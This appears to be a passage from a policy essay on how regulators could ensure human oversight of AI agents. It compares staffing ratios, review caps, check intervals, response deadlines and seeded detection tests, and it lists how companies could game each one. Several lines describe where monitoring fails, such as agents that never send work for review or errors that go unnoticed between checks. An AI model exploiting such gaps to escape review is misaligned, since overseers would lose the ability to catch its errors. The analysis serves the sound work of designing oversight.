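A more pessimistic view is that no staffing level would be enough. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has identified the "practical impossibility" of meaningful live oversight for long-running autonomous processes. Manheim and Homewood argue that some systems act too quickly for a person to intervene, and that others are too poorly understood. They consider live supervision meaningless for AI-written changes to complex software, for example, because even the programmers working on it often don't know what a change will affect. Automatic tests or mathematical proofs may still catch problems in such changes.

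If that is right, a ratio could do harm by making an unsafe system look supervised. Suppose the shop's agents each took 1,000 actions a minute. An operator couldn't follow even one of them, yet the shop would meet any ratio a regulator could reasonably set if it had one operator per agent.

The objection applies most strongly to watching or approving each action as it happens. People can also decide beforehand what an agent may do, approve the few irreversible actions, and review a sample of finished work. These tasks don't have to grow in proportion to the number of actions. The shop could let its agents refund up to $50 and require approval above that, so one person's decision about the limit would cover thousands of refunds.

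Such limits still depend on someone anticipating what could go wrong. A thousand fraudulent refunds of $49 would pass unnoticed unless the shop also capped the daily total. Where people can neither set adequate limits in advance nor intervene in time, a regulator would have to restrict what companies may use agents for, because changing the number of supervisors wouldn't help.

### Comparing five possible rules

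| Rule | What it measures | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio for each risk class | Staff available for the agents | Classify agents as low-risk or merge them |
| Cap on review load | Requests per person | Bundle requests or have agents ask less |
| Maximum unattended run | Time since the last human check | Make empty checks or restart agents |
| Maximum response time | Speed of answers | Answer hastily or have agents ask less |
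| Minimum detection rate in seeded tests | Share of planted faults caught | Plant obvious faults or warn operators |

**A ratio for each risk class** would avoid treating an agent that sorts emails like one that moves money. Suppose the law allowed 5 high-risk or 20 low-risk agents per operator. The shop would need eight operators if all forty of its agents were high-risk, but only four if it could reclassify thirty of them as low-risk. The same agent may do both high-risk and low-risk work, so it could be safer to classify actions instead of agents. An email agent would then need closer supervision only when it was about to delete a mailbox.

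**A cap on review load** would adjust to how much review the agents need, but the law would need to list actions that always require review, such as payments above a certain amount. It would also need a rule for bundled actions, perhaps counting each refund in a bundle separately.

**A maximum unattended run** limits how long an error can continue, but only if the check finds it. Suppose an operator checks each agent every T minutes and has a probability d of noticing an error at each check. If errors start at random times and remain visible, the average time until someone notices one is:

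T × (1/d − 1/2)

With checks every 30 minutes and a 40% chance of noticing an error at each check, an error goes unnoticed for an hour on average. Halving the interval to 15 minutes would halve that delay if the checks stayed as good. But without extra staff, each check would have to be half as long. If the chance of noticing an error then fell to 20%, the stricter rule would make oversight worse, raising the average delay to 67.5 minutes.

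The formula also assumes that each check is an independent chance to notice the error. But someone who has missed an error once may well miss it again, which would make the delay longer.

A fixed interval may also put the checks at the wrong times, because errors tend to cluster. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that misreads a failed test, edits the wrong file and is then misled by the result. Statistical models that used an agent's earlier errors made better predictions than models that ignored them, both in coding sessions with 52 errors and in a separate set of 9,017 decisions with 270 failures. Yan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and the error labels in the coding sessions provisional.

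These findings support making checks more frequent after an error. A rule might normally require a check every 30 minutes, but every 5 minutes for an hour after someone finds a mistake. Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide when a person should take over from the AI. It did better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout, but they tested it only in simulations. Such a rule would also require the fewest checks from companies that never found any mistakes, even if they never looked for them.

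A maximum response time matters most when waiting is dangerous, as with a stalled robotaxi. For many office agents, a slow answer only delays the work. A fast answer doesn't help if the agent asks too late. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a question asked after an irreversible action is only a notification. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that a person needs the right evidence, so a regulator would have to check what information the operator saw and when.

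**A minimum detection rate** is the only one of the five rules that directly measures whether people notice errors. Reid and colleagues recommend placing artificial failures, known bad results and replays of past near misses among the requests. For past cases, reviewers with enough time establish the right answer, and the company then compares it with what operators catch under their normal workload. If operators catch 95% of faults when they have plenty of time but 60% during a normal shift, the workload is probably a large part of the problem.

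The tests need a large sample. Suppose the law required operators to show, with 95% confidence, that they detect at least 80% of faults. An operator tested on 14 planted faults would have to catch all of them, and one with a true detection rate of 90% would fail about three times out of four. With 100 planted faults, the operator would have to catch 87, and one with the same 90% rate would pass about 88% of the time.

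If 2% of the shop's reviews contained planted faults, testing one operator 100 times would take 5,000 reviews, or more than nine working weeks. The six operators together would complete 100 tests in about eight working days, but their combined score could hide one person who misses nearly every fault. A regulator could check the group every month and each person every few months.

An independent tester would have to choose the faults, since a company could pick easy ones. The tester would also have to count false alarms. Even a well-designed test would reveal nothing about agents that never send their work to a person.

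A regulator could let each company choose its own ratio of agents to operators, then use a detection test to check whether operators still notice errors at that ratio. A company that declared seven agents per operator would have to pass the test at that workload, and pass again with fourteen if it wanted to raise the number to fourteen. An inspector could check the declared ratio at any time from identifiers and rosters.
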